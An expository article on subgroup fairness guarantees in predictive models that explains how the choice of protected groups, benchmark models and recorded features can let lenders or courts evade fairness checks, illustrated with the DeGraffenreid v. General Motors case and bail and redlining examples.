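# How the choice of protected subgroups and benchmark models can defeat a fairness guarantee

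## What a subgroup fairness guarantee promises, and who sets its terms

A subgroup fairness guarantee is a mathematical statement that a predictive model works acceptably well for each of many groups of people, as well as for the population as a whole. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to inform decisions about individuals. A model with a good average record can still work badly for a small group, since its errors there barely move the average. From about 2017, computer scientists responded with guarantees that cover large collections of overlapping groups. Every such guarantee depends on earlier choices about which groups count, which facts about people go into the data and, for one important type of guarantee, which other models the deployed one has to match. The company or agency whose model is under examination often makes these choices.

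### A lender and its two models

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past applicants and wants a model that predicts who will repay. The lender is the decision-maker, meaning the company, agency or person who builds or deploys the model and, unless someone intervenes, sets the terms on which others judge it. An auditor is anyone else who checks the model for unfair treatment. A feature is a recorded fact about an applicant, such as income, missed payments or date of birth. A protected attribute is a trait on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment, which in this example is age. The textbook chapter *Classification* lists race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth among the categories that US law recognises.

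A loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts. The lender's loss is the share of its decisions that turn out wrong, either because a borrower defaults or because the lender refused someone who would have repaid. (A real lender never learns what the refused applicants would have done, a difficulty that the example leaves out.)

Two lists complete the set-up. The subgroup collection, G, is the list or family of groups that the guarantee covers. It may contain only "everyone" and "applicants over 65", or it may run to every group that a small decision tree over the features can pick out. The benchmark class, H, is the set of models against which an auditor compares the deployed model, group by group. Here H contains models A and B, with these losses:

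| Model | Over 65 (1,000 people) | 65 and under (9,000 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 8% | 10% |
| B | 15% | 17% | 16.8% |
| B for the over-65s, A for the rest | 15% | 8% | 8.7% |

A lender that looks only at the overall figure will prefer A to B. The multi-group guarantee rules A out. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, gave the guarantee its general form. For a deployed model f:

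L_g(f) ≤ min over h in H of L_g(h) + ε, for every g in G.

This means that on every listed group, the deployed model's loss is at most that of the best benchmark model for that group, plus a small allowance ε. "Agnostic" means that nobody assumes any benchmark model is perfect. "PAC", short for "probably approximately correct", means that the learning algorithm meets the bound with high probability. Suppose ε is two percentage points. Model A fails on the over-65s because its loss is 28%, above the limit of 17% (15% plus 2 points). Model B fails on the population as a whole because its loss is 16.8%, above the limit of 12% (10% plus 2 points). The combination in the last row passes on both.

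That combination is not in H. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that the best benchmark models for different groups typically disagree, so a single rule that does well on all the groups generally has to come from outside the class. Combining the models is easy when the groups don't overlap. But if G also contains the self-employed, a self-employed woman of 70 belongs to two groups with perhaps two different best models, and the lender can give her only one answer. Blum and Lykouris (2019) proved in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* that a suitable rule still exists when the loss is the plain error rate. They also interpreted the guarantee in economic terms, to mean that no group would gain much by leaving to found its own lending agency.

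### Parity and calibration

Most fairness criteria compare groups, and parity means that some rate is equal across them. Under demographic parity, a lender that approves 60% of younger applicants also approves 60% of those over 65. Under equality of opportunity, a lender that refuses 10% of creditworthy younger applicants also refuses 10% of creditworthy older ones.

The multi-group guarantee compares the deployed model with other models on the same group, while parity compares the groups with each other, so a model can meet one standard and fail the other. The lender could equalize Model A's error rates by worsening its predictions for younger applicants until they too were wrong 28% of the time. Blum and Lykouris object to such levelling down where accurate predictions are in each group's interest. A lender could also reach parity in approvals by approving the right number of older applicants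 but choosing them at random. The combined model in the table satisfies the multi-group guarantee but errs almost twice as often on older applicants as on younger ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the groups differ. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* sets out the view that decision-makers should discount differences that past injustice produced, but a guarantee about predictive accuracy does not discount them.

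A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk of default do default. Calibration by group applies the same test within each group, but it is a weak test on its own. Suppose 300 of a lender's 1,000 older applicants would default, and the lender gives all 1,000 a score of 30%. The score is perfectly calibrated for the group. But suppose 500 of them have never missed a payment, and only 50 of those would default, compared with 250 of the other 500. If the lender refuses anyone scored above 20%, it turns away 450 people with clean records who would have repaid.

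Multicalibration closes this gap by requiring calibration within every group in a large collection, G, of overlapping groups. If G includes "over 65 with no missed payments", for example, a score of 30% violates this requirement when the people in that group who receive it default 10% of the time. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea. A group need not be defined by a protected attribute, as long as a computation of limited complexity can identify it from the data. Multicalibration compares scores with actual outcomes, so it needs no benchmark class, but it depends on G and the features as heavily as the multi-group guarantee does.

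### The best possible predictor

The best possible predictor, or Bayes optimal predictor, is the model with the lowest loss achievable from the recorded features. When the loss is the share of wrong decisions, *Classification* states that this model predicts repayment if more than half of the people with exactly the same recorded features as the applicant repay. The model is a useful reference point, but usually nobody can build it because too few people share any one combination of features.

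The best possible predictor satisfies the multi-group guarantee whatever groups G contains. With an ordinary loss, a group's loss is the average over its members. The best predictor already makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss for each combination of features, and a group is a collection of such combinations, so no model that uses the same features can have a lower average loss on any group. A decision-maker whose model is close to the best possible therefore runs little risk of violating the guarantee when an auditor adds groups to G or models to H. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out, however, that even the true probabilities are unlikely to achieve parity in error rates between groups.

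This reasoning fails for some losses. One is the plain average of the false positive rate (here, the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves) and the false negative rate (the share of good borrowers whom it refuses). For this loss, Blum and Lykouris constructed two overlapping groups such that no single rule can come close to the best model on both. A wrongful approval adds more to the false positive rate in a group with fewer defaulters, so the better decision for one person can differ between two groups she belongs to. Rothblum and Yona found the same impossibility for a loss that combines accuracy with a requirement to treat similar people similarly.

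The more important limit is that the guarantee depends on what the lender recorded. If the lender never stored missed payments, and nothing else in the file distinguishes careful older borrowers from careless ones, then the best possible score is 30% for all 1,000 of them. That score is also multicalibrated for every group that anyone can still define. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that their true probabilities are conditional on the information available to the algorithm. They mention the extreme case in which the only recorded attribute is membership of a disadvantaged group, and say that multicalibration may then barely protect that group's qualified members. Removing a feature can therefore both shorten the list of groups that anyone can define and lower the standard for the best available prediction.

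### How a decision-maker can weaken the guarantee

Rothblum and Yona point out that a decision-maker who intends to discriminate against a subgroup can delete the features needed to define it within G. If the subgroup is already in G, the decision-maker can fill H with classifiers that are bad for it. Rothblum and Yona conclude that the guarantee is meaningful only relative to the particular G and H, and that these choices "should be scrutinized separately".

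If the lender erases dates of birth, "over 65" drops out of G, "everyone" remains, and model A passes. Older applicants fare no better, because a model can often infer age from the remaining data, such as pension income or the length of a credit history. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this discrimination based on redundant encoding. Its best-known form is redlining, the denial of financial services to particular neighbourhoods. Auditors can also use redundant encoding. If pension income nearly identifies the over-65s, a G that includes groups defined by pension income contains a near-copy of the deleted group. Deletion is most effective at defeating the guarantee when G is a short list of named traits, or when the lender removes every feature that could stand in for the group.

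Changing the benchmark class is simpler. If the lender removes B from H, model A has only itself to match. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, notes more generally that when H holds a single model, deploying that model meets the guarantee exactly on every group, without any data. The benchmark class has a rough counterpart in US discrimination law, the less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the same business need with less harm to a protected group. There too, much depends on which alternatives are considered.

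The two choices seem to need separate scrutiny, because choosing one well does not make up for choosing the other badly. Even if G includes every group, the guarantee does little for a group that every benchmark model serves badly. It also doesn't cover a group missing from G, however good the benchmark models are.

The formal definition also includes a minimum group size, which can have the same effect. Rothblum and Yona promise nothing to groups whose share of the population is below a threshold, γ, because nobody can estimate a group's loss reliably from too few records. But someone has to choose γ. The over-65s make up 10% of the lender's applicants, so a γ of 15% excludes them from the guarantee even though they are still on the list, just as deleting their dates of birth would.

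Newer versions of the guarantee replace the cut-off with a sliding scale. In the bounds that Sun and colleagues start from, the allowance grows as a group shrinks, so a group one hundred times smaller gets an allowance roughly ten times larger. Okoroafor multiplies each group's shortfall by the group's share of the population before comparing it with ε. The over-65s are a tenth of applicants, so model A's 13-point shortfall on them counts as 1.3 points, below the allowance of 2. Model A, which failed under the original formula, therefore passes with the same G, H and ε. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the permitted shortfall would be 200 points, which is no limit. The remedy is to demand a smaller ε, but that requires more data. Under the paper's general method, a promise of 2 points to every group with at least a 10% share takes roughly a hundred times as many records. Readers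 of this type of guarantee need to know whether ε applies before or after the weighting.

### Deliberate manipulation and careless choices

Rothblum and Yona wrote about a decision-maker who means to discriminate, but each of these choices can also be made without that intention. A lender may erase dates of birth because it sincerely believes a model cannot be unfair about what it does not contain, an approach that *Classification* calls ineffective and sometimes harmful. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a learning algorithm that focuses on the more profitable part of the population to increase the institution's returns, and gives everyone in a poorer community the same low score. Dwork and colleagues describe a vendor who deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to build up a bad record for it, and a less malicious vendor who picks members at random and damages the group's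 record anyway.

There are also defensible reasons for a short list. The data requirement is usually manageable, since the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but computation can be an obstacle. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, learning a multicalibrated predictor for a collection of groups is as hard as a notoriously difficult problem in learning theory. A narrow G is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, though its effect on the omitted group is the same whatever the intent.

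In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) use the title term for the deliberate practice of adding or removing sensitive attributes to make a model look fair, or of trying many fairness measures and reporting only a favourable one. In the dispute over the COMPAS risk score for criminal defendants, the news organisation ProPublica charged that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to receive a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Meding and Hagendorff call the case arguably the most famous instance of fairness hacking, but say they cannot assert that either side did it intentionally.

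Their experiments also show that a longer list of groups can make a disparity harder to detect. Each group added to G makes the guarantee stricter on paper, but it also adds a comparison to the statistical test. More comparisons raise the chance of a false alarm, and the usual correction for this widens the margin of error on every finding. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on a US health survey to predict patients' use of medical care and tested it on 134 yes-or-no attributes. For race, the gap in equality of opportunity was 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After correction for 134 comparisons, the interval included zero. A decision-maker could therefore hide a real disparity by adding irrelevant attributes to G. They propose choosing the attributes, on stated principles, before anyone analyses the data.

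In the mathematics, G, H, ε and γ are inputs to a learning algorithm, which leaves open who should choose them. Dwork and colleagues base their framework on a measure of which individuals count as similar. They expected a regulator to impose that measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, because they did not want fairness to depend on trust in the vendor. Blum and Lykouris allow the comparison models to come from the designer, third parties or the groups themselves, so older applicants who know of a better model for people like them could propose it.

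## Black women at General Motors: when only single traits count as groups

In 1976 a federal judge in St. Louis ruled that US employment law covered black women only as members of two larger groups, black people and women, and not as a group of their own. As a result, five black women who had worked for General Motors (GM) lost their case. In effect the judge chose G, the collection of groups that a fairness guarantee covers, and left black women out of it. Four computer scientists later described the same gap mathematically and built a test for it and a procedure to repair it.

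### The hiring record and the layoffs

The fullest figures come from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's 1977 decision in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*. Before 1970 GM employed one black woman at its St. Louis plant, as a janitor. Until 1 May 1970 it kept women off the assembly line except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production. GM said this was because state law limited women's working day to nine hours and barred employers from putting them near moving machinery. GM employed some women in the cushion room, where workers made seats and upholstery, but none of them was black.

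GM then hired 6 black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 it had 155 black women in a workforce of about 8,500, or 1.8%. According to population statistics in the opinion, black women made up nearly 22% of metropolitan St. Louis. Emma DeGraffenreid, the first-named plaintiff, applied in 1968 and again in June 1973, when GM hired her. She said she would have applied in 1965 if GM had not discriminated.

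In January 1974, during a recession, GM cut the plant's workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. Its agreement with the United Automobile Workers required it to lay off the most recent hires first, and it laid off workers hired after 24 May 1968. GM had opened the assembly line to women almost two years after that date, so none of the women who then joined the line had enough seniority to stay. Every black woman at the plant except the janitor lost her job.

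The layoff rule used a single feature, the date of hire, so it treated everyone with the same date alike. But an employee's date of hire depended partly on when GM had been willing to employ people like her. The plaintiffs argued that layoffs by seniority therefore perpetuated GM's earlier discrimination, and they sued on behalf of black women only.

### The ruling, the appeal and later cases

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), refused to hear a claim of discrimination against black women as a distinct group. Judge Wangelin had found no earlier decision that treated them as a special class. He thought that combining the bans on race and sex discrimination would create a "super-remedy" that the drafters of the law had not intended. The plaintiffs could sue over race, sex, or either in the alternative,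 but not over the two combined. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, quotes the judge's warning about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", and about opening Pandora's box.

His G therefore contained "black people" and "women" but not "black women", and this determined which evidence could help the plaintiffs. He concluded that the seniority system could not be perpetuating sex discrimination because GM had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Crenshaw observes that those women were white. Wangelin thought the plaintiffs had a viable race claim but wanted to merge it with another suit against GM, *Mosley*. The *Mosley* judge declined, and Wangelin then dismissed the whole action. The *Mosley* plaintiffs eventually won part of their case, which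 did not deal with the seniority system.

The records identified black women well enough for the appeal judges to count them year by year, and a table of hires by race and sex together would have shown the pattern. The only obstacle was the legal definition of a group, which treated race and sex separately.

The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit said that it did "not subscribe entirely" to this reasoning, but it neither adopted nor replaced the rule on combined claims. It upheld the dismissal of the claims under Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Act, because the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in *Teamsters* (1977), while the appeal was pending, that a genuine seniority system is not unlawful merely because it may perpetuate discrimination from before the Act. The Eighth Circuit did revive the separate race claim. A fuller G would probably not have saved the plaintiffs' challenge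 to the layoffs, since the Supreme Court's rule protected the seniority system whichever group it harmed.

Crenshaw cites *Jefferies* (1980), in which the Fifth Circuit departed from the 1976 ruling and held that Title VII does protect black women as a group. But black women still had difficulty representing other plaintiffs. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), the Ninth Circuit doubted that a woman who complained of discrimination as a black woman could represent white women, so she had to prove her case with statistics about black women alone. They held between 0% and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts in the years at issue. The court noted that promoting two black women would have produced the expected number, and it was unwilling to find even a preliminary case of discrimination. In *Payne v. Travenol* (1982), the question was whether two black women could represent black men.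 Black women thus risked being judged too different from other plaintiffs to represent them, even though the 1976 ruling did not let them sue as a separate group.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, reduced the problem to four cells. Take 1,000 loan applicants, 250 in each combination of race and sex, and a model that approves black men and white women and nobody else:

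| Approved | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 250 of 500 |
| White | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 250 of 500 |
| Total | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |

An auditor who checks race and sex separately finds a 50% approval rate for every group, yet the model rejects every black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to fix the result of an election, but they stress that it can also arise inadvertently. The GM plant fit the pattern less neatly, because the company kept most women of any race out of production.

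Their test asks for parity with the population as a whole. For every group g in G:

(share of the population in g) × |approval rate in g − overall approval rate| ≤ γ.

In this formula, γ limits the product of a group's size and its disparity. (Rothblum and Yona used the same letter for a minimum group size.) The product is 0.5 × 0 = 0 for black applicants as a whole and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for black women. The model therefore fails for any γ below 0.125 if G includes black women, but passes even with γ set to zero if G includes only single traits. A second version of the test compares false positive rates and counts only members whose true outcome is negative when measuring a group's size.

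Multiplying by group size makes this test lenient towards small groups, as Okoroafor's weighting does. GM's 1974 layoffs removed about 25% of all workers and 99% of black women, a gap of about 74 points. But black women made up only 1.8% of the workforce, so the product is about 0.013. An auditor would object to the layoffs with γ set at 0.01 but not at 0.02. The group was small largely because GM had hired very few black women. The longer an employer keeps a group out, the less weight this test gives to the treatment of the few members who get in. An auditor can guard against this by also testing hiring against the local population, where black women's share was far from negligible.

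### How the learner and the auditor repair a model

To fix a model that fails, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs, a learner and an auditor. The learner starts with the most accurate model it can find. The auditor searches G for the group with the largest violation and adds a penalty for that violation. The learner then finds the model that best balances accuracy against all the penalties so far, the auditor checks the average of all the learner's models, and the cycle repeats. The final system picks one of these models at random for each decision.

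We can work the four-cell example by hand. If repayment is a coin flip unrelated to race or sex, every model is wrong half the time, so only the penalties affect which model the learner picks. G contains the single traits and the four combinations. The approval rates below for each round are averages over all the models up to that round.

| Round | New model approves | Black men | Black women | White men | White women | Largest violation |
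|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black men, white women | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.125 |
| 2 | Black women only | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.094 |
| 3 | Black women, white men | 33% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 0.063 |
| 4 | White men only | 25% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.031 |

After the first round the cells tie, and in this example the auditor picks black women. The learner then produces a model that approves only them. White men are now worst off, with no approvals against an overall rate of 37.5%, so the auditor penalises that gap. The third model overshoots for black women, and the fourth corrects this. If the auditor next penalises the low rate for black men, the learner approves all men and the largest violation rises again, to 0.05. These swings shrink over many rounds.

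The lottery is an odd sort of fairness, because each of the four models treats some group very badly and an applicant's treatment depends on which model is drawn. The guarantee covers a group's average treatment, and the same researchers concede in their second paper that statistical definitions of this kind guarantee "essentially nothing" about how an individual will fare.

Kearns and colleagues proved that one version of the procedure gets close to the most accurate lottery over models that meets the fairness limit, in a manageable number of steps. The proof assumes that the learner can always find the best model and the auditor can always find the worst-treated group. Their experiments used ordinary regression in place of these perfect searches. They also used a simpler version of the procedure, for which convergence is proven only in the limit.

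### The Communities and Crime experiment

In the main test, the model predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime, using public records. The researchers set the cut-off so that about 30% of the communities counted as high-crime. A false positive is a community that the model wrongly labels as high-crime. The researchers treated 18 features as protected, including each community's racial make-up, average incomes by race and the racial composition of its police. G contained every group that can be defined by applying a cut-off to a weighted sum of those features.

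Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) report the fuller results in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. Without any fairness limit, the model was wrong 12% of the time and its worst violation was 0.026, which equals a 26-point gap in false positive rates for a group making up a tenth of the population. The procedure brought the violation below 0.005, or under 5 points for a group of that size, while the error rose to 16%. Removing all detectable violations raised the error further, to about 21% in the first paper's results, still below the 30% that comes from labelling every community low-crime.

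The auditor's regression might have missed worse violations than these. To check, the researchers cut the protected features to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and tested each of 400 groups. At the start, the largest violation was 0.028, and 61% of the groups exceeded 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds, every group was below 0.0028. The unrestricted model's false positives fell more heavily on communities with many white and relatively few black residents. By the seventh round the bias was against mainly black communities, and by the thirteenth it had reversed again.

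Parity on single traits can fail to protect subgroups in practice, not only in the contrived four-cell table. Kearns and colleagues trained models on four datasets for parity on one protected attribute at a time, then audited the subgroups. On three of the four, these models were much less fair to subgroups than models trained for subgroup fairness. The exception was a dataset of law students, where parity on single attributes was enough to produce subgroup fairness. That dataset had only four protected attributes, but a short list does not guarantee this result, since another dataset with three showed a large gap.

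The researchers measured everything on the same records they had used for training, so the results show that the procedure can even out disparities in a given dataset, but not how well it works on new cases. On one dataset, of adult incomes, the procedure had not converged after roughly 180,000 rounds, though it still produced usable compromises between accuracy and fairness along the way. Subgroup unfairness seems common enough in ordinary models to be worth checking for, but there is less evidence about how much accuracy is lost by removing it.

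### Why checking many groups is hard

Checking one group is easy because the auditor only has to compare two rates, but d yes-or-no attributes can be combined into 2^d groups. That makes 262,144 groups for 18 attributes. For the 134 attributes in Meding and Hagendorff's health survey, there are more than 10^40, too many for any auditor to check one at a time.

As with multicalibration, the main obstacle is computation, not the amount of data. Kearns and colleagues argue this from a link between unfairness and prediction. If a model treats a group differently from everyone else, membership of that group helps to predict the model's decisions. In the four-cell example, knowing an applicant's sex or race alone doesn't help to predict the decision, but the rule "rejected if a black woman, otherwise approved" is right 75% of the time. Finding a badly treated group therefore amounts to finding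 a rule, within the family G, that predicts the decisions better than chance.

Learning theorists had already studied that search, which they call weak agnostic learning, and had shown that it is intractable in the worst case even for simple families of rules. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions, therefore, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding the violations in every dataset, even when G contains only combinations of yes-or-no traits. But standard learning methods often succeed on real data despite the worst-case results, and wherever they succeed at this prediction task, they also work for auditing.

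More recent theory still needs a reliable search. Okoroafor's 2026 paper on multi-group learning, for example, assumes an "oracle", a routine that returns the best-fitting model in a class. The paper's advance concerns how much data a learner needs.

When an auditor finds a group with a large gap, anyone with the data can confirm it in seconds. Finding no such group is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one search method failed to find one. A company that reports no large gaps across thousands of subgroups should therefore say how it searched, and ideally let someone else search by other methods.

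### Can every group have protection?

Judge Wangelin's worry about permutations has a mathematical counterpart. For any model that makes mistakes, we can define a group as the people it got wrong, and its error rate on that group is 100%. If G includes every possible set of people, only a perfect model is fair, and the guarantee is useless. Kearns and colleagues raise this objection and regard demanding fairness for every possible set as a form of overfitting, in which the auditor fits the definition of the group to chance patterns in one dataset.

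They reply by restricting G to a family of limited complexity, with groups defined through protected attributes alone. The measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of people that the family can divide in every possible way. If that number is small relative to the number of records, a disparity in the data is very likely to reflect a real one, for all the groups at once. Almost any sensible family includes "Black women", but it will not normally include "everyone the model misclassified", because no simple rule about race, sex or age picks those people out.

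The judge's concern about multiplying protected groups looks weaker given that two races and two sexes give only four combinations, which a court can handle. The plaintiffs asked for only one combined group, whose hiring history set it apart from both white women and black men. Crenshaw also argues that courts were inconsistent. A white man who complains of reverse discrimination relies on a combination too, since his employer may treat white women and black men perfectly well. She found no case in which a court had rejected such a claim on the ground that the law does not protect compound classes, so judges had apparently been accepting one combined group for years without recognizing it as one.

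Limiting the complexity of the groups still leaves open which family of groups to use. The statistics work equally well for combinations of race and sex and for combinations of eye colour and shoe size. The reasons to prefer race and sex are moral and legal, such as past exclusion, present disadvantage or a statute. Someone therefore has to choose the groups, either a legislature, as with those named in New York City's hiring-algorithm law, or the people affected, as when a company lets outsiders propose groups.

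Facebook chose its own G in the hate-speech rules that ProPublica reported in 2017, which Kearns and colleagues cite as an example of a G built from combinations. The rules listed race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation and serious disability or disease, and they protected any group defined by a combination of those traits. Black women, whom the court in St. Louis had refused to recognise as a group, therefore counted as one. But ProPublica's headline was that the rules "protect white men from hate speech but not black children". White men were protected because race and sex were both on the list, while black children were not because age was missing. Facebook's G was finer than the judge's and simple to apply, but it still left out a group that most people would think deserved protection at least as much as white men. Finding that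 omission required testing a trait that the company had not listed.

A more basic criticism is that adding cells to a table misses the point of studying combined disadvantage. Crenshaw, writing decades before these metrics existed, argued that simply including black women "within an already established analytical structure" would not solve the problem. She was concerned with how racism and sexism interact to place some people at the bottom of a hierarchy. The test of Kearns and colleagues does not account for hierarchy. In the four-cell example it scores the rejection of white men exactly as it scores the rejection of black women, and in the crime data the first disparity it flagged was in the treatment of mainly white communities. A defender can answer that a measurement should report disparities wherever they occur and leave people to judge which of them are unjust. That seems right, but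 it means that passing the test cannot establish that a decision-maker has treated a disadvantaged group justly.

In *Moore*, as Crenshaw describes it, separating black women from other women left Moore with numbers too small to prove anything, although the figures for all women at the company showed a large disparity. Crenshaw wanted black women to be able to bring claims on behalf of everyone the employer had disadvantaged, and a G containing only the narrowest groups would work against that. The families that Kearns and colleagues propose avoid this problem because they include all combinations of traits, and therefore broad groups as well as narrow ones. Under such a G, Moore could have used the figures for women, for black employees and for black women together.

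## Risk scores that discriminate by leaving information out

The court in St. Louis left black women out of G although GM's records identified them. A decision-maker such as a lender or a court can get a similar result by discarding the facts that distinguish one member of a group from another. Its risk scores can still be perfectly calibrated, but the people it wrongs may no longer form a group that anyone can identify from the data.

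### A calibrated score that detains no white defendants

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, imagined a decision-maker who wants to release every white defendant awaiting trial, however dangerous, without facing a charge of discrimination. He applies one rule to everybody, which is to detain anyone whose risk of reoffending exceeds 30%. Black and white defendants both reoffend at an overall rate of 20%. He uses facts such as prior arrests to sort black defendants into three risk levels, but he ignores those facts for white defendants and gives them all the average score. The example specifies only the percentages. These group sizes fit them:

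| Score | Black defendants | Reoffenders among them | White defendants | Reoffenders among them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 0 | 0 | Release |
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 1,000 | 200 | Release |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 0 | 0 | Detain |

Within each race, every score matches the reoffending rate of the people who receive it, so the scores pass a test of calibration by group. Yet the rule detains 200 black defendants and no white defendants. Of those 200, 120 would not have reoffended. If risk varies among white defendants as it does among black defendants, 200 white defendants also have a 40% risk but go free.

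Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" whatever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. A white defendant with a long arrest record belongs to "white defendants", 20% of whom reoffend, and also to "white defendants with long arrest records", 40% of whom do. Calibration by race gives no reason to treat 20% as his risk of reoffending. Hu's objection applies to scores made in good faith too, but it also explains the bail scheme, which works because the decision-maker picks the group whose average suits him.

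### Adding noise to one group's data

Giving a thousand people the same score might attract attention, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues also describe a subtler method. The decision-maker starts with accurate risk estimates for the group he favours and adds random noise to them. He then fits an ordinary statistical model that predicts the real outcomes from the noisy estimates. The noisy estimates are less informative, so the new scores lie closer to the group's average. The scores are still calibrated because he fitted the model to real outcomes.

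Suppose he replaces 60% of white defendants' arrest records with records drawn at random from other white defendants. If a defendant's file contains a high-risk record, there is a 40% chance that the record is really his, in which case his risk is 40%. Otherwise the record is unrelated to him, and his expected risk is the white average of 20%. The refitted score is therefore 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20% = 28%, just under the threshold. Defendants with low-risk records get a score of 16%. The scores vary plausibly from person to person, but all of them are below the threshold, so he still releases every white defendant.

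Someone who sees only the scores and the outcomes cannot detect this discrimination, because a model that used all the available information would produce the same pattern if the courts had kept poor records on white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that nobody can tell without further information whether the data was noisy from the start or the decision-maker made it so.

Unequal error rates can suggest that a score discriminates, but they don't prove it. In the table, the rule detains 15% of the black defendants who would not have reoffended (120 of 800) and none of the white ones. But scores built in good faith can also produce gaps. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own risk model from records in Broward County, Florida, the source of the COMPAS dispute, and applied a single threshold that detained 30% of defendants. It detained 32% of black defendants who did not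 go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14% of white ones. They attribute the gap to a real difference between the two groups' risk distributions, partly because more black defendants had prior arrests.

Leaving information out can even create parity in false positive rates. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) took risk scores for black defendants in Broward County, merged low-risk and high-risk people into ever larger groups, and gave everyone in a group its average score. As the scores converged, fewer people crossed the 25% detention threshold and the false positive rate fell. It matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores had become almost useless. A randomly chosen reoffender then had a 57% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen non-reoffender, compared with 50% for random guessing. The black defendants still detained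 were there largely by chance and were not especially dangerous.

Broad labels such as "low" and "high" risk can also hide discrimination. Suppose an agency labels 200 black defendants high risk, half with a true risk of 50% and half with 30%. It also labels 200 white defendants high risk, all with a true risk of 40%. Both groups reoffend at 40%, so the label looks calibrated. The low-risk category contains 300 black defendants, each with a 10% risk, and 500 white defendants, 100 with a 30% risk and 400 with a 5% risk. Both groups average 10%, so this label looks calibrated too. Yet a black defendant with a 30% risk is jailed while a white defendant with the same risk is released. Corbett-Davies and Goel make this point with hypothetical risk curves. An auditor needs the finer scores behind the labels to detect the double standard.

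### Redlining with a neighbourhood score

A decision-maker can discard information about a group to favour it, as in the bail scheme, or to exclude it, as in redlining. Hiding individual differences gives every member the group's average risk score, so the group's riskiest members are treated as safe if that average is on the safe side of the cut-off, and its safest members are treated as too risky if it is not.

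Redlining also needs no separate treatment by race. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that bases everyone's score on postal code alone. Black applicants tend to live in areas with higher default rates, but within each area black and white applicants default equally often. Take two neighbourhoods with 1,000 applicants each, where the bank refuses anyone scored above 15%:

| | Neighbourhood Y | Neighbourhood Z |
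|---|---|---|
| Higher-income applicants, 5% of whom default | 900 | 600 |
| Lower-income applicants, 55% of whom default | 100 | 400 |
| Average default rate, which becomes everyone's score | 10% | 25% |
| Decision | Approve all | Refuse all |

Suppose that 100 of the applicants in Y and 800 of those in Z are black, and that income doesn't vary with race within either neighbourhood. The scores are then calibrated for both races. The bank approves 11% of black applicants and 82% of white ones. If it used income instead, it would approve 63% of black applicants and 85% of white ones. It would also make 1,500 loans instead of 1,000, with 75 defaults instead of 100. The neighbourhood score therefore costs the bank money and excludes 600 good risks in Z. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, and Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the term originally covered ignorance as well as prejudice.

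The bank's policy fits more than one of the discriminatory practices that Dwork and colleagues list in their appendix "Catalog of Evils". It is redlining, and an instance of the broader practice of cutting off business with a segment of the population in which a protected group is over-represented, even if the group isn't a majority there. The policy also lets the bank rebut a claim of discrimination by pointing to any of the 120 higher-income white applicants it refuses in Z. Dwork and colleagues use the term "reverse tokenism" for rejecting an obviously qualified applicant from outside the protected group in order to make this defence.

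Multicalibration detects the policy as long as income is in the data, because a reasonably rich collection G includes "higher-income applicants in Z". Their score is 25% and their default rate is 5%, a gap of 20 points. The usual repair would lower their scores to 5%, and the other 400 applicants in Z would then need a score of 55%.

If the bank deletes income from its records, two residents of Z who differ only in income have identical records, so no group can include one and leave out the other. The same score then passes, just as the lender's 30% score for older applicants passed when its files left out missed payments.

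Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold the algorithm responsible only for groups that it could have identified efficiently from the available data. Their reason is that when an auditor later finds a set of people who did better than their scores implied, the algorithm may have missed a pattern it could have found, or those people may have been lucky. This limit seems fair to an analyst who receives a fixed dataset, but it is too generous to a bank that decided what the dataset would contain.

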